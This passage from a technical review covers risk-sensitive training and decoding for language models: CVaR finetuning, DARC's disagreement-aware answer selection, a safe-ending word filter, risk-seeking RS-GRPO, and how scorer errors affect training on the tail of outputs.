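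Some of the published numbers are inconsistent, however. For the model finetuned at 0.9, the worst 60% of answers have an average positive sentiment of 0.69, and the worst 80% have an average of 0.89. The answers between those points would have to average 1.49, but positive sentiment is a probability and can't exceed 1. The larger models' results are also strangely regular. The five models finetuned at fixed levels have 20 harmlessness scores in all. Every score is exactly 0.05 higher for Pythia-2.8B than for Pythia-70M, and 0.11 or 0.12 higher for Llama. Separate training runs on such different models should not produce such uniform gaps. Without an explanation, the larger models add little independent evidence, and the size of the gains is uncertain.

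### Choosing among finished answers

A system can also avoid risk without finetuning, by writing several answers and choosing carefully among them. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, give each candidate several scores, either from different people or from a reward model that rates slightly reworded versions. They choose the candidate with the highest value of

−(1/β) × ln(average of exp(−β × score))

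A larger β gives low scores more influence. Suppose three people rate one answer 9, 9 and 3, and another 7, 7 and 6. The first has the higher mean, 7 against 6.67. With β at 1, the adjusted values are 4.1 and 6.5, so the method chooses the second. One variant keeps every candidate whose adjusted value is close to the best, then picks the one whose scores vary least.

In *DARC*, risk means disagreement among raters about a single answer, whereas CVaR finetuning deals with variation among the answers a model might write. *DARC* therefore applies no penalty if every rater misses the same harmful detail.

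Zou and colleagues tested the method with human ratings on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions. Separate groups of raters guided the choices and evaluated them.

| Prompts | Selection method | Average rating | Average for the worst tenth of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Highest mean score | 7.56 | 6.73 |
| All | Variant with least disagreement | 8.08 | 7.62 |
| Most disputed fifth | Highest mean score | 7.62 | 6.10 |
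| Most disputed fifth | Variant with least disagreement | 8.34 | 7.60 |

The cautious choice improved the average as well as the tail, possibly because a high mean based on a few conflicting scores is more likely to be an overestimate. When a reward model did the scoring, the same variant slightly lowered the average reward. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MT-Bench, it fell from 4.53 to 4.46, while the variation between reworded versions fell from 6.50 to 5.29.

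Rewording is only a rough substitute for asking several people. Its rank correlation with human disagreement was 0.65, which fell to 0.41 after Zou and colleagues controlled for average reward and answer length. Using 16 rewordings adds only about 3% to the running time, because most of that time is spent writing the candidates. But no selection rule can help if every candidate is bad.

### Filtering words by the chance of a safe ending

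Einbinder and colleagues intervene earlier by rejecting any next word after which the predicted chance of a safe ending falls below a cut-off. In practice, their program draws a limited number of candidate words from the base model and takes the first that passes. If none passes, it takes the candidate with the highest predicted chance.

If the predictions were perfect and at least one first word passed, every finished answer would be safe at any cut-off above zero. The prediction for a finished answer would be 1 if it was safe and 0 if it wasn't, so the last word of an unsafe answer could never pass. After each word that passed, at least one possible next word would also pass, because the predictions for the possible next words average to the current prediction. Any unsafe answers must therefore come from wrong predictions or from steps where no drawn word passed.

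Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with the exponential reweighting from *Controlled Decoding*. They also added random noise to the predictions, with a standard deviation twice that of the predictions. The table gives the percentage of harmless answers on three sets of safety prompts.

| Prompts | Base model | Reweighting | Filter | Reweighting with noise | Filter with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
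| HH-RLHF | 84 | 90.5 | 93.5 | 89.0 | 94.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76 | 79.5 | 93.5 | 79.5 | 87.5 |
| BeaverTails | 86 | 88.5 | 92.5 | 87.0 | 89.5 |

The filter did better in every row, but most of these figures have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so only its advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF is clear. The filter should tolerate small prediction errors, since an error matters only if it puts a word on the wrong side of the cut-off.

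These gains required settings that let the filter change up to 45%, 85% and 65% of answers that would have been safe anyway, in the order of the table. A user can lower that limit to 5%, but the filter then catches fewer unsafe answers. Over the full range of settings, the filter's answers stayed closer to the base model's than those of the other steering methods, and were about as helpful at a similar level of safety.

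### When the best outputs matter most

For problems with checkable answers, a user can generate many attempts and discard the failures, so the upper tail matters more than the lower one. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore trains models to be risk-seeking. Its method, RS-GRPO, modifies GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and favours those with above-average rewards. In place of the difference from the average, RS-GRPO uses

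(1/β) × (exp(β × reward) / group average of exp(β × reward) − 1)

*Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (Yu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that when answers are either right or wrong, this multiplies the ordinary training signal by a factor that depends on how often the model solves the problem. With β at 2, the factor is 1.95 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and 0.47 for one it solves 90% of the time, so training concentrates on rare successes.

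A β of −2 swaps the two factors. This risk-averse version would concentrate on prompts where failure is rare and therefore hardest to see in a good average. Chaudhary and colleagues' batches instead favour prompts on which the model often does badly.

RS-GRPO solved more problems than GRPO within a given number of attempts, across five models and six benchmarks. With several hundred attempts, GRPO sometimes did worse than the model before training, which suggests it had narrowed the range of solutions. RS-GRPO avoided this drop for some models, but not for Qwen2.5-7B or Llama3.1-8B-Instruct.

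Yu and colleagues extended the method to diffusion language models, which start from masked text and reveal several tokens at a time. They use a larger β while most of the text is still hidden and reduce it as more appears. On the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, a model with 1.7 billion parameters improved its average single-attempt accuracy from 3.9% to 9.6%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose by about 10 percentage points. However, they chose their training checkpoints and β schedules using the same benchmark results, which probably makes the gains look larger. The trained models also gave more varied answers, including wrong ones, which is useful when a program can check them but could be harmful when every answer goes straight to a user.

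### When the scorer is wrong about the tail

Tail-based training depends heavily on how the scorer ranks the worst outputs. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are harmful and that the scorer puts four fifths of them in its lowest 5%. Harmful answers make up only 16% of that tail. The other 84% are harmless answers that received low scores, perhaps because they discuss violence in history. Training on this tail could teach the model to avoid the subject. The remaining fifth of the harmful answers would lie outside the tail, so training would do little to reduce them.

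A separate evaluator can reveal some of these errors. Liu and colleagues used Google's Gemma 4 31B to judge safety, and it rated their adjustable model about the same as the separate models on all three tasks. Zou and colleagues used human raters and also combined three reward models. Einbinder and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both to label the training answers and to judge the final ones, so the same mistakes could affect both steps.

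Even a perfect scorer can't rate a harmful answer that never appears in the sample. If a model produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, there is only a 3% chance of seeing one among the 32 answers Liu and colleagues generated per prompt in training, and a 6% chance among the 64 in testing. Such answers would also make up only 1% of the worst tenth of answers, the smallest share they trained on.

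Gagne and Dayan's sampler could help here if it sampled from the lower tail instead of avoiding it. With accurate predictions and α = 0.05, it would produce those harmful answers 20 times as often, raising the chance of finding at least one among 32 answers from 3% to 48%. Training could then reduce each example's weight to correct for the oversampling.
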